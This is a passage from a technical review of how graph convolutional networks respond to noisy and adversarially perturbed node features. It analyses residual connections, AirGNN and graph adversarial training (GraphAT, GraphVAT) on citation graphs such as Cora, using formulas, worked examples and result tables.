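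This depends on homophily. If connected nodes usually belong to different classes, the useful differences between them have high frequency, and the filter removes them along with the noise. This is consistent with the poor accuracy of GCNs on Zhu and colleagues' synthetic graphs with weak homophily.

The GCN tolerated noise less well than the theory of the filter would suggest. NT and Maehara added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05 to the features and compared several models. As the noise grew, the GCN and the models that ignore the graph overfitted to it. Two simpler designs, which apply the filter twice before any trained weights, tolerated the noise better. NT and Maehara attribute this to the GCN's first weight table, $W_0$, which trains on features that have passed through the filter only once and can still fit the remaining noise. On clean Cora data, the order of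 filtering and training made little difference. The GCN reached 80.0%, and the version that filters first and then applies an ordinary two-layer network reached 80.9%.

### Residual connections and abnormal features

If smoothing repairs corrupted nodes, a connection that lets a node's own features bypass the smoothing should make them more vulnerable. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, tested this. Such a connection is called a residual connection, and deeper graph networks use it to avoid over-smoothing. In a network called APPNP, an ordinary two-layer network first processes each node's own features, and the results $X_{\text{in}}$ then pass through a series of smoothing steps:

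$$X^{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,S X^{k} + \alpha\, X_{\text{in}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, each step mixes in 10% of the values first computed from the node's own features, so their share never falls below 10%, however many steps follow. With $\alpha = 0$, there is no residual connection, and the node's own features lose influence at each step while the features of surrounding nodes gain influence.

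Liu and colleagues replaced the features of a random 10% of the nodes with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. They measured accuracy separately on these abnormal nodes and on the normal ones, averaging over ten random choices of the abnormal nodes. They tested APPNP, the GCN and GCNII (a deep variant of the GCN), each with and without residual connections and with up to 16 layers.

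Without residual connections, adding layers greatly improved accuracy on abnormal nodes until over-smoothing set in, but it reduced accuracy on normal nodes beyond about two layers for the GCN and GCNII and about ten for APPNP. With residual connections, accuracy on normal nodes kept rising with depth (except in the GCN, where this kind of residual connection works poorly), but accuracy on abnormal nodes barely improved. Results on Citeseer and Pubmed were similar to those on Cora.

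The *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* gives exact accuracies on Cora for APPNP and for AirGNN, the method Liu and colleagues propose. Each table cell shows the accuracy on abnormal nodes, then on normal nodes.

| Share of abnormal nodes | APPNP with residual | APPNP without residual | AirGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7% / 77.3% | 46.9% / 76.1% | 47.4% / 79.1% |
| 10% | 17.0% / 71.2% | 44.2% / 70.9% | 43.3% / 74.1% |
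| 20% | 19.3% / 62.2% | 38.1% / 59.9% | 36.2% / 62.5% |
| 30% | 17.8% / 53.0% | 35.4% / 49.7% | 33.7% / 52.7% |

At 10%, removing the residual connection raised accuracy on abnormal nodes from 17.0% to 44.2% and barely lowered accuracy on normal nodes. Random guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%, so the version with the residual connection had lost nearly all useful information about the abnormal nodes. Because those nodes' own features were pure noise, the 44.2% accuracy without the residual connection is strong evidence for the repair argument.

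The results for normal nodes support the opposite view, that smoothing spreads perturbations. On clean data, APPNP classified 84.2% of the test nodes correctly. With noise in 10% of the nodes, its accuracy on the untouched nodes was only 71.2%, and with noise in 30%, only 53.0%. Their own features had not changed, so the noise must have reached them along the edges. Smoothing therefore helped some abnormal nodes and harmed some normal ones in the same experiment.

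The perturbations here are also large. A vector of 1,433 standard normal numbers has a length of about 38, the same as the vector for a paper containing every word in Cora's vocabulary. The experiment shows what happens when some nodes hold meaningless data, as when a new social network user has no profile yet. It is weaker evidence about small changes that an attacker has chosen carefully.

### AirGNN sets the balance for each node

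A single value of $\alpha$ applies to every node, even though a low value helps nodes with abnormal features and a high one helps the rest avoid over-smoothing. AirGNN instead calculates a separate residual weight for each node at every step, based on how far the node's original values are from those of its neighbourhood.

The method comes from changing one term of an optimisation problem. Multiplying by $S$ is equivalent to taking one step of gradient descent on the Laplacian penalty, adjusted for each node's number of connections. Adding APPNP's residual connection is equivalent to adding a second penalty, on the squared distance between each node's smoothed values and its original ones. Because the distance is squared, a deviation ten times as large is penalised a hundred times as much, which keeps an extreme node close to its original values even if those values are corrupted. Liu and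 colleagues penalise the unsquared distance instead, which allows larger corrections.

Solving the new problem step by step gives a simple rule. Let $x_i$ be the node's original values and $y_i$ its values after the latest smoothing step. The new values are

$$(1-\beta_i)\,x_i + \beta_i\,y_i, \qquad \beta_i = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\lVert y_i - x_i \rVert},\; 0\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that one tunes on validation data. Take $\tau = 0.5$. If a node's original values are 0.6 away from the smoothed ones, $\beta_i$ is 0.17, and the node keeps 83% of its original values. If they are 10 away, $\beta_i$ is 0.95 and it keeps 5%.

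In both cases the result is exactly 0.5 away from $y_i$. The residual connection can therefore never move a node more than $\tau$ away from the smoothed values, however extreme its features are. A fixed residual weight of 0.1 has no such limit. It would move the node 1 unit away if its features were 10 units from the smoothed values, and 10 units away if they were 100 units from them.

AirGNN gave abnormal nodes smaller residual weights than normal ones, as intended. On Cora with 10% abnormal nodes, the average residual weight $1 - \beta_i$ in the last step was 0.002 for abnormal nodes and 0.076 for normal ones. As the table shows, AirGNN was about as accurate on abnormal nodes as APPNP without a residual connection. At 10%, it was about three points better on normal nodes, a difference only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs. On clean data, its accuracy was close to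 APPNP's (83.9% against 84.2%).

AirGNN is better at repairing an abnormal node than at protecting its neighbours. The first smoothing step sends the abnormal values to the neighbours before any $\beta_i$ has reduced them, so accuracy on normal nodes fell from about 84% to 74% at 10% noise. On some other datasets, AirGNN's accuracy dropped quickly when many nodes were abnormal, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a threshold tuned on clean data. Retuning the threshold on noisy validation data recovered much of the lost accuracy on a co-authorship graph.

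They also tested deliberate changes, using Zügner and colleagues' attack to alter up to 80 features for each of 40 random test nodes. The ordinary network without a graph was the most vulnerable model and AirGNN the least, and AirGNN's lead grew with the number of changes. This supports the view that neighbours help a node whose own features are under attack. The deliberate changes were harder to detect than noise. On Cora, attacked nodes kept an average residual weight of 0.013, about a sixth of that for normal nodes, whereas noisy nodes had kept almost none.

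The attack computes its changes on a simplified GCN, so it doesn't account for AirGNN's rule. An attacker who accounted for the rule could keep each node close enough to its neighbours to avoid a large correction, or move the neighbours in the same direction so that the node didn't stand out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how AirGNN performs under heterophily. It would probably overwrite many uncorrupted nodes in heterophilous graphs, because it treats disagreement with neighbours as a sign of corruption.

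### What the attacker can afford

The two positions assume different attackers. In the simple case of a plain average over $n$ nodes with perturbations $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the average shifts by $(r_1 + \dots + r_n)/n$. The attacker may have a separate limit $\epsilon$ on the length of each node's perturbation, or a single limit $\epsilon$ on the total, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared lengths.

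| Limit | Perturbation | Shift of the average | With $n = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ per node | One node only | $\epsilon/n$ | $0.11\,\epsilon$ |
| $\epsilon$ per node | All nodes, in independent random directions | about $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$ | $0.33\,\epsilon$ |
| $\epsilon$ per node | All nodes, in the same direction | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| $\epsilon$ in total | All nodes equally, in the same direction | $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$ | $0.33\,\epsilon$ |

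Random perturbations partly cancel, so their sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The last row shows the most that an attacker with a total limit can achieve. With nine nodes, each receives a perturbation of length $\epsilon/3$, and the combined length is $\sqrt{9 \times \epsilon^2/9} = \epsilon$.

In a network without a graph, an attacker who perturbs the target by $\epsilon$ shifts its representation by $\epsilon$. The average reduces this shift to a ninth if the attacker controls only one node, and to a third if the perturbations are random or the limit applies to the total perturbation. The average gives no protection against an attacker who can perturb every node by $\epsilon$ in the same direction. Feng and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to this last attacker, while NT and Maehara's analysis concerns random noise.

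A GCN's weights differ from those of a plain average, which changes the numbers slightly. If an attacker applies the same perturbation to all three nodes of the path, the two-layer factors add up to 0.924 at either end and 1.125 in the middle, so the middle node moves 12.5% further than it would without smoothing. If the limit is instead on the total perturbation across nodes, the largest possible factors are 0.56 at an end and 0.65 in the middle. Under that limit, no node's factor can exceed 1 on any graph, because the largest eigenvalue of $S$ is 1.

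The total limit looks less reassuring when the attacker wants to cause many errors at once. For the nine papers that all cite one another, the attack in the last row of the table shifts each paper's average by $\epsilon/3$, and the nine shifts again have a combined length of $\epsilon$. In a network without a graph, spending the same budget on one paper would move only that paper. Here, the attack causes errors on all nine if the correct class leads by less than the shift at each.

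Mafi and colleagues' coordinated attack on Cora cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 16.0%, with a total limit of 10 over the whole graph. Divided among 2,708 papers, that limit allows a change of about 0.2 per paper, where adding one word counts as 1. (This assumes that the model receives word entries of 0 and 1; many implementations rescale them, which would make the same change relatively larger.) No real text could produce these fractional changes, but they are much smaller than the noise in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which left APPNP with 65.7% overall accuracy when 10% of the nodes were abnormal.

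The two results are only roughly comparable because the models differ, but geometry explains much of the contrast. A random vector of length 38 in 1,433 dimensions has a component of only about 1 in any particular direction. A change of length 1 in the direction to which the weights respond most can therefore change a given score as much as random noise 38 times as long. Random noise is weakened further because the noise at different nodes partly cancels.

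An attacker achieves far less when limited to a handful of whole-word changes. Mafi and colleagues adapted their attack to single targets on Cora, using 40 correctly classified papers in each of five runs. Five word changes to the target itself succeeded in 23.0% of cases, and five changes to its neighbours alone succeeded in 19.0%. Most predictions survived, so small budgets favour the defender. Attacking only the neighbours worked almost as well as attacking the target because a GCN gives a paper's own words little special weight.

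### Nodes with few and many neighbours

The calculation also implies that a node's vulnerability depends on its number of neighbours. With one neighbour, a plain average covers two nodes, so corrupting one of them shifts the average by $\epsilon/2$. With eight neighbours, the shift is $\epsilon/9$. Well-connected nodes should therefore be the safest when attackers can corrupt only a few nodes, but extra neighbours provide no protection when attackers can perturb every node, and can even make a hub more vulnerable.

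Feng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared an ordinary GCN with GraphVAT, their combination of GraphAT and VAT, on nodes with one or two neighbours, three to five, and six or more. On nodes with one or two neighbours, GraphVAT's accuracy was on average 5.45% higher across the three datasets (probably a relative gain, like the other improvements in the paper). On nodes with six or more, it was no more accurate than the GCN on Cora or NELL.

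The gains from the training were largest at nodes with few neighbours, where averaging does the least to stabilise a prediction. This fits the view that a large neighbourhood already steadies a node's prediction and that the training partly makes up for a small one. If the training helped mainly by blocking perturbations from neighbours, one might expect the largest gains at nodes with many neighbours, since they have the most sources of perturbation.

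However, the comparison measured clean accuracy, so it involved no perturbations. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak results on sparsely connected nodes to a lack of useful information from neighbours. For well-connected nodes in NELL, they suggest that the GCN was already underfitting and that further regularisation made this worse. The penalty's design may also contribute, because it worked best when it compared each node with only one or two randomly sampled neighbours, which covers the whole neighbourhood of a sparsely connected node but only a fraction of a hub's.

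Results under actual attack also support this case. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found that nodes with many neighbours were harder to attack, although the attackers could change edges as well as features. The attackers were also limited to a fixed number of changes per target, and averaging over more neighbours should help under that kind of limit.

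## Penalising disagreement between neighbours: graph adversarial training

Averaging cannot stop an attacker who perturbs every node in the same direction, so a GCN needs weights that respond less to the perturbation. Graph adversarial training (GraphAT) is a way to train such weights. Feng and colleagues considered ordinary adversarial training insufficient for graphs because it treats each node as an independent example and ignores the influence of its neighbours. GraphAT instead trains on perturbations that make a node's prediction disagree with its neighbours' predictions, and adds a penalty on that disagreement to the loss.

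### The objective

GraphAT minimises

$$\Gamma \;+\; \beta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} d\big(f(x_i + r_i),\, f(x_j)\big)$$

$\Gamma$ is the GCN's usual training loss, the cross-entropy on labelled nodes plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. The other term is the graph adversarial regulariser. $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, $f(x_i)$ is the prediction for node $i$ given its features and the graph, and $d$ is a measure of divergence such as Kullback-Leibler. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the regulariser. The perturbation $r_i$ is the one that raises the same divergence the most:

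$$r_i = \arg\max_{\lVert r \rVert \leq \epsilon} \; \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} d\big(f(x_i + r),\, f(x_j)\big)$$

This is a minimax problem like that of Mądry and colleagues, but with disagreement between neighbours in place of the loss on the correct label. The regulariser uses no labels, so it can cover every node. On Cora, the cross-entropy is computed on 140 papers and the regulariser on all 2,708, including the 1,000 test papers.

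Because both predictions in the regulariser depend on the weights, a training step can reduce the divergence in three ways, and the formula doesn't favour any of them. The step can move the perturbed node's prediction towards its neighbour's, move the neighbour's prediction towards the perturbed node's, or make the perturbed node's prediction less sensitive to $r_i$.

### One training step

Feng and colleagues approximate the maximum with a single gradient step. A training step then goes as follows.

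1. Run the GCN on the clean features to get a prediction for every node.
2. Sample $K$ neighbours of each node and add up the divergences between its prediction and theirs.
3. Backpropagate this sum to the features, with the weights held constant. The result is a gradient $g_i$ for each node.
4. Scale each gradient to length $\epsilon$, which gives the perturbation $r_i = \epsilon\, g_i / \lVert g_i \rVert$.
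5. Run the GCN again with the perturbed features, and compute the divergence between each new prediction and the clean predictions of the sampled neighbours.
6. Multiply the total by $\beta$, add the ordinary loss, and update the weights.

The sampling in step 2 gives every node a similar number of comparisons, although some nodes have one neighbour and others have dozens. In step 4, GraphAT can use the gradient directly because the predictions for a node and its neighbour nearly always differ a little. VAT needs a more elaborate approximation because it compares a node's predictions with and without the perturbation, and the gradient of that divergence is zero at the clean features.

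Taken literally, the formula perturbs one node at a time and would need a separate forward pass for each of Cora's 2,708 papers. Feng and colleagues count only one additional forward pass, so step 5 must perturb all the nodes together. The prediction for each node then reflects its neighbours' perturbations as well as its own. Feng and colleagues rejected existing graph attacks for training because those attacks build a separate altered graph for every target, which takes too much memory.

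### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes, a node predicts (0.8, 0.2), and its only sampled neighbour predicts (0.7, 0.3). The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.7} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.026$$

The table shows what happens if a perturbation can shift the node's probabilities by 0.1 either way.

| Node's prediction | Divergence from (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|
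| (0.8, 0.2), unperturbed | 0.026 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.116 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.023 |

The worst case for the regulariser is a prediction of (0.9, 0.1). If the first class is correct, this perturbation makes a correct prediction more confident, which does not help an attacker. Moving the prediction towards the wrong class first brings it closer to the neighbour's, and it would have to reach about (0.47, 0.53) before the divergence returned to 0.116. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence changes these numbers but not the direction of the worst-case perturbation.

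The gradient shows when this happens. If the node gives the first class probability $p$ and the neighbour gives it $q$, the divergence rises with $p$ at the rate

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This is positive when the node is more confident in the first class than its neighbour and negative when it is less confident. The perturbation therefore always moves the node's prediction away from the neighbour's. If the neighbour were at (0.9, 0.1) instead, the perturbation would move the same node's prediction down to (0.7, 0.3), closer to a misclassification, and the divergence would rise from 0.044 to 0.154.

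The rates for several neighbours add up. For neighbours at 0.7 and 0.9, the rates are 0.54 and −0.81, so the sum is negative and the node moves down. With $K = 1$, the direction would depend on which of the two neighbours the sampling picked.

Training on a perturbation that raises confidence in the right class can still help against real attacks. For small changes, a prediction responds about equally strongly to $r$ and $-r$, so weights that reduce the response to one also reduce the response to the other. The benefit depends on whether an attacker would also perturb along that direction. This holds with two classes, because the prediction can only shift between them, but with seven classes the direction that separates a paper from its neighbour may not be the one that leads most quickly to a wrong answer.

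### Comparison with a fixed Laplacian penalty

The graph Laplacian penalty also discourages disagreement between neighbours, and it needs no perturbations. Feng and colleagues expect GraphAT to work better for two reasons. Its perturbations adapt to the current weights and predictions, whereas the older penalty is static. The perturbed nodes also act as extra training examples.

A first-order approximation shows what the perturbation adds. When $\epsilon$ is small, the contribution of node $i$ to the regulariser is about

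$$\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} d\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\,\lVert g_i \rVert$$

The sum is an ordinary smoothness penalty that uses a divergence instead of the squared difference. The new term, $\epsilon \lVert g_i \rVert$, penalises nodes whose disagreement with their neighbours would grow quickly if their features changed.

For two classes and one neighbour, the length of $g_i$ is the size of the rate from the worked example multiplied by how steeply the node's probability responds to its features. If the node and its neighbour agree exactly, the rate and the new part are both zero, however sensitive the node is. A finite perturbation still produces some divergence there, but less than if the two disagreed. Shifting a node from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.1) adds 0.037 if its neighbour is also at (0.8, 0.2), but 0.090 if the neighbour is at (0.7, 0.3). GraphAT therefore does least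 to reduce sensitivity at nodes that already agree with their neighbours, and most nodes do in a graph with strong homophily.

Feng and colleagues did not train a GCN with a plain Laplacian penalty, which would have tested their reasons directly. Some of their older baselines use such a penalty, but they also differ from a GCN in other ways. Varying $\epsilon$ gives some indirect evidence. GraphAT's clean accuracy was good for every value between 0.0001 and 0.01. At 0.0001 the perturbation is a hundredth as long as at 0.01, so the regulariser should be close to an unperturbed smoothness penalty. Much of the gain on clean data may therefore not depend on the perturbation.

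Feng and colleagues support the extra-examples argument with evidence from the first few epochs (passes over the training data), when GraphAT's accuracy rose faster than the ordinary GCN's. The supervised loss was then about 100,000 times larger than the regulariser, because an untrained model gives all nodes similar, nearly random predictions. They concluded that such a small regulariser could not explain the faster rise and credited the additional examples instead.

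However, the extra examples enter the loss only through the regulariser, so they should have had equally little influence. Dropout is a more likely explanation. It randomly sets some of the network's values to zero during training, which usually slows early progress. Feng and colleagues turned it off in GraphAT to keep training stable, but the GCN they compared it with used Kipf and Welling's settings, which include dropout.

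### GraphVAT adds a penalty on each node's own change

GraphVAT adds a virtual adversarial term to the loss, which also covers the nodes that already agree with their neighbours:

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(f(x_i + r_i^v),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

For an unlabelled node, $\tilde{y}_i$ is the model's prediction on the clean features, so the term penalises any change from that prediction. For a labelled node, $\tilde{y}_i$ is the true label, and the term works like ordinary adversarial training. The perturbation $r_i^v$ is separate from $r_i$ and has its own limit, $\epsilon'$.

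The two perturbations of a node can oppose each other. If the node at (0.8, 0.2) has a neighbour at (0.7, 0.3) and is labelled with the first class, the graph perturbation raises the probability of that class, because this increases the disagreement with the neighbour. The virtual perturbation lowers it, because this moves the prediction further from the label. GraphVAT evaluates the two perturbations in separate terms, so they don't cancel.

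### Settings and cost

GraphAT has six settings. Three are found in any GCN (the size of the hidden layer, the penalty on the weights and the dropout rate), and the others are $\beta$, $\epsilon$ and $K$. GraphVAT adds $\alpha$, $\epsilon'$ and a small number $\xi$ used to approximate the virtual perturbation. Feng, He and colleagues' published code uses these values to reproduce their results on the citation graphs.

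| Method and dataset | $K$ | $\epsilon$ | $\beta$ | $\epsilon'$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAT, Cora | 2 | 0.01 | 1.0 | – | – |
| GraphAT, Citeseer | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | – | – |
| GraphVAT, Cora | 2 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| GraphVAT, Citeseer | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| VAT alone, Cora | – | – | – | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| VAT alone, Citeseer | – | – | – | 0.05 | 0.5 |

In the paper, accuracy was best with the regulariser's weight $\beta$ around 0.1, which roughly balanced the supervised loss and the regulariser. Larger values made the regularisation so strong that the model underfitted the labelled data. The published code uses 0.5 and 1.0, but the difference seems to matter little on the citation graphs. With $\beta$ and $K$ both fixed at 1, tuning $\epsilon$ alone gave 73.6% on Citeseer and 82.5% on Cora, compared with 73.4% and 82.5% when all three were tuned.

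NELL was much more sensitive. An earlier version of the paper by Feng and colleagues reports that the same fixed values reduced GraphAT's accuracy on NELL from 62.3% to 45.4%. The regulariser was far larger on this graph, possibly because it has 210 classes, and reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 or 0.01 restored satisfactory accuracy. A value of $\beta$ that works on one graph therefore won't necessarily work on another.

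Accuracy fell sharply as the perturbation length $\epsilon$ rose above 0.01. Feng and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that perturbed nodes must still resemble real data.

Suppose a paper contains 20 words from the vocabulary and its normalised features add up to one. Each word then has the value 0.05, and the feature vector has a length of about 0.22. A perturbation of length 0.01 is less than 5% of that length, and a fifth as large as the change from deleting one word. In this example, GraphVAT's virtual perturbation, with $\epsilon' = 1.0$, is more than four times as long as the feature vector. This is hard to call small, and it doesn't fit the assumption that perturbed nodes should resemble real data.

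Accuracy was highest when the number of sampled neighbours, $K$, was one or two, and it dropped considerably in some runs with three or five. Feng and colleagues traced the drops to early stopping, which ended those runs after a few dozen epochs because the loss on the validation nodes had stopped falling. They expected the runs to recover without early stopping.

They also tried choosing neighbours with a probability that rose with the number of connections, fell with it, or followed PageRank, a measure of a node's importance in the graph. The accuracies of the four sampling rules differed by at most about 1.2 percentage points on each dataset, and no rule was best on all three. They kept uniform sampling because it needs no extra computation.

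**Training time.** GraphAT adds one forward pass and one backward pass to each training step, and GraphVAT adds two of each. The earlier version of the paper gives the average time per epoch, measured on a server with two Intel Xeon processors.

| Method | Citeseer | Cora | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.042 s | 0.024 s | 1.170 s |
| GraphAT | 0.489 s | 0.126 s | 4.620 s |
| GraphVAT | 0.800 s | 0.216 s | 5.725 s |

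GraphAT took 4 to 12 times as long as the GCN and GraphVAT took 5 to 19 times as long, which is more than expected from the number of extra passes. This is probably because a paper's word features are almost all zeros, which makes them fast to multiply, while a gradient step makes nearly every entry nonzero. That would also explain why the slowdown was worse on Citeseer, with 3,703 word features, than on Cora, with 1,433. The extra time is still minor on graphs of this size, since accuracy levelled off after about 100 epochs with either method, which is about 49 seconds of training for GraphAT on Citeseer.

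### The 2019 robustness test

To test robustness, Feng and colleagues added graph adversarial perturbations with $\epsilon = 0.01$ to the features and measured the fall in accuracy, which they report as a percentage of each model's clean accuracy. The last column of the table shows that percentage applied to the clean accuracies from their main experiments. The NELL results appear only in the earlier version of the paper.

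| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Relative fall | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Citeseer | 69.3% | 21.1% | 54.7% |
| GraphAT, Citeseer | 73.4% | 4.1% | 70.4% |
| GCN, Cora | 81.4% | 6.6% | 76.0% |
| GraphAT, Cora | 82.5% | 1.6% | 81.2% |
| GCN, NELL | 61.2% | 54.8% | 27.7% |
| GraphAT, NELL | 62.3% | 53.7% | 28.8% |

GraphAT reduced the accuracy lost to the perturbations from about 15 percentage points to 3 on Citeseer, and from about 5 to 1 on Cora. These reductions are much larger than its gains in clean accuracy, so on the citation graphs GraphAT improved robustness as well as clean accuracy. The GCN's losses are striking for such small perturbations. A change equivalent to about a fifth of a word per paper, spread over many words and probably applied to all papers at once, made the GCN lose about one in five of its correct answers on Citeseer.

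On NELL, GraphAT gave almost no protection. The regulariser there compares an entity's prediction with that of a relation node, which has no words or label, so the labelled data barely constrains the relation node's prediction. Feng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for GraphAT's weak clean accuracy on NELL, where VAT alone did better. They don't explain the robustness result, and the later version of the paper leaves it out. But it is their only robustness test on a graph where neighbouring nodes don't share a class, and it suggests the defence depends on homophily.

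The test on the citation graphs favours GraphAT. The attack uses the same kind of perturbation that GraphAT trains on, and in the published settings it also has the same length. The regulariser runs over the whole graph, including the test nodes, so the model has already trained on perturbed versions of the nodes it is tested on. An inductive test would remove this advantage.

The attack is also weaker than it could be, since it maximises disagreement between neighbours rather than classification errors. As in the worked example, part of the perturbation may make correct predictions more confident. An exact attack on the correct label with the same limit would raise the classification loss at least as much, and probably cause more errors. The perturbation also comes from a single gradient step, so projected gradient descent might find changes that GraphAT doesn't resist. Feng and colleagues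 tried neither attack, and they didn't measure the effect of random noise of the same length. Because they report only one figure for the whole test set, we can't tell how much of the damage came from a node's own features and how much from its neighbours.

### Agreement between neighbours after training

Feng and colleagues also checked whether GraphAT makes connected nodes agree more. They averaged the Kullback-Leibler divergence over connected pairs, once for test nodes and once for the whole graph.

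| Connected pairs | Ordinary GCN | With GraphAT |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, test nodes | 0.132 | 0.127 |
| Citeseer, whole graph | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| Cora, test nodes | 0.345 | 0.308 |
| Cora, whole graph | 0.333 | 0.299 |

GraphAT reduced the divergence on test nodes by about 4% on Citeseer and 11% on Cora. Feng and colleagues intended this reduction, but it is modest, and they don't report how much it varies between runs. Greater agreement between neighbours on clean data also can't account for most of the gain in robustness, because GraphAT's advantage under attack was much greater on Citeseer, where that agreement hardly changed. The sensitivity part of the regulariser, $\epsilon \lVert g_i \rVert$, is a better candidate, although they didn't measure it. Nor did they report the divergence after a perturbation, which is the quantity that GraphAT minimises.

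They interpret the lower divergence as a sign of better generalisation and robustness. This doesn't follow, because a model that gave every node the same prediction would have a divergence of zero and be useless. About 19% of Cora's citations link papers from different subfields, and a good model should give very different predictions for the two papers. Suppose a model gave every paper's true subfield a probability of 90% and divided the other 10% evenly among the remaining six. It would classify all of Cora correctly, with a divergence of zero on citations within a subfield and about 3.5 on the others. Its average over all citations would be about 0.67, twice the GCN's.

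Lower confidence also reduces the divergence, even when the predicted classes stay the same. The predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) have a divergence of 0.116. If the model becomes less certain about both nodes and predicts (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), the divergence falls to 0.022. The measurements on Cora and Citeseer could reflect either effect.

### GraphVAT under edge attacks

*Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022) independently tests GraphVAT against attacks on edges, which GraphVAT was not designed to resist. The two attacks were the method of Zügner and colleagues and a version of projected gradient descent for edges. After the model had been trained, the attacker could change as many of a target node's edges as the node originally had. The experiment used 1,000 test nodes as targets and averaged the accuracy over ten training runs.

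| Training method | Cora, Zügner and colleagues | Cora, projected gradient | Citeseer, Zügner and colleagues | Citeseer, projected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 5.3% | 7.0% | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| Batch VAT | 12.3% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 28.3% |
| GraphVAT | 10.4% | 20.7% | 10.7% | 30.3% |
| Spectral adversarial training | 69.5% | 69.6% | 67.1% | 67.0% |

GraphVAT roughly doubled or tripled the GCN's accuracy under attack on Cora, but it still misclassified about 80% to 90% of the targets. Batch VAT, a form of virtual adversarial training without a neighbour penalty, did about as well overall, so the penalty added little or nothing to VAT against the attacks tested. Batch VAT was slightly ahead under the attack of Zügner and colleagues on all four datasets in the study, while GraphVAT was slightly ahead under projected gradient descent on three of them.

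This is unsurprising for a method that perturbs only features. When an attacker connects a paper to several papers from another subfield, the GCN averages their unaltered words into the first paper's representation, so resistance to small changes in those words doesn't help. Training the model to match each node's prediction to those of its neighbours may even make it more likely to predict the wrong class.

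Spectral adversarial training, the paper's proposed method, perturbs the main components of the propagation matrix during training and discards the rest. Its much higher accuracy may be partly due to the choice of attack. Both attacks optimised their edge changes against an ordinary GCN rather than the defence being tested, so an adaptive attack could reduce the gap.

### The directional variant and more recent methods

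Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust graph convolutional networks with directional graph adversarial training*, agree that perturbations from neighbours make GCNs more fragile, but they restrict each node's perturbation to directions that lead towards its neighbours' features. For a paper in Cora, this means increasing the values of words that a cited paper contains and reducing those of words it lacks. They combine this with a regulariser against worst-case perturbations.

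The restriction makes the perturbation more like the effect of message passing, which also pulls a node's representation towards those of its neighbours. It also greatly reduces the options, since a perturbation to a paper with four citation links can only combine four directions, while an unrestricted one can use all 1,433 word features. The worst perturbation in this smaller set can't do more harm than the worst unrestricted one of the same length. The most harmful directions are probably those towards neighbours from other classes, since moving towards papers from the same subfield should seldom cause an error.

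The two methods can therefore train on opposite changes. GraphAT moves a node's prediction away from its neighbour's, while a step towards the neighbour's features would normally bring the predictions closer. Hu and colleagues report that their method improves both the robustness and the accuracy of GCNs, and that it performs better when very few labels are available. The result with few labels resembles Feng and colleagues' finding that the gains were largest at nodes with few neighbours, since in both cases the training helps most where the model has the least information.

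A more recent relative abandons the neighbour penalty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, repeat the claim that changes at one node spread through the graph, and cite GraphAT as a way to prevent this. Their own method, PerturbEmbedding, adds perturbations to the hidden representations in every layer and trains the model to predict the correct labels in spite of them. To show that this covers feature perturbations as well, they expand the first layer's calculation. In the notation used here, a change $\Delta$ to the features gives

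$$S(X + \Delta)W_0 = S X W_0 + S \Delta W_0$$

The last term is what the perturbation contributes to each node's representation after mixing, whether the perturbation began at that node or at a neighbour. Perturbing the representation directly can therefore imitate an attack through neighbours without comparing any two nodes' predictions. However, it doesn't imitate how such attacks are correlated, because a single perturbed paper changes all its neighbours' representations in the same direction, while perturbations added separately to each representation need not share a direction.

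PerturbEmbedding can use random or adversarial perturbations. For the adversarial version, Yang and colleagues train a separate generator network because they consider computing gradients for every perturbation too slow. They report better robustness and accuracy than earlier methods on several datasets and types of graph network.

*AdvSynGNN* (2026) uses adversarial regularisation for nearly the opposite purpose to GraphAT. Its perturbations must be sufficiently varied and have a limited spectral norm, the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. According to one of its propositions, training on them in effect adds two penalties to the ordinary loss, one on the model's sensitivity and one that encourages uniformity. By the same proposition, this makes the model depend less on neighbours having the same label on graphs with weak homophily.

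GraphAT's regulariser increases that dependence because it penalises every disagreement between neighbours, even when the two nodes belong to different classes. However, the proposition's conditions limit only the model's sensitivity and the size and variety of the perturbations. They don't involve homophily, so the statement about weak homophily is an interpretation that doesn't follow from them alone.

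## Smoothing each node's own prediction: virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) compares each node only with itself, so it does not assume that neighbours belong to the same class. Two linked papers from different subfields can keep opposite predictions without penalty, as long as small changes to their words don't change either prediction much.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for ordinary neural networks in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, and gave a fuller account in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They observed that training on random noise often leaves a model vulnerable in one particular direction, so they smooth the prediction in the direction to which it is currently most sensitive. They call the method "virtual" because the model's own prediction on the clean input replaces the missing label.

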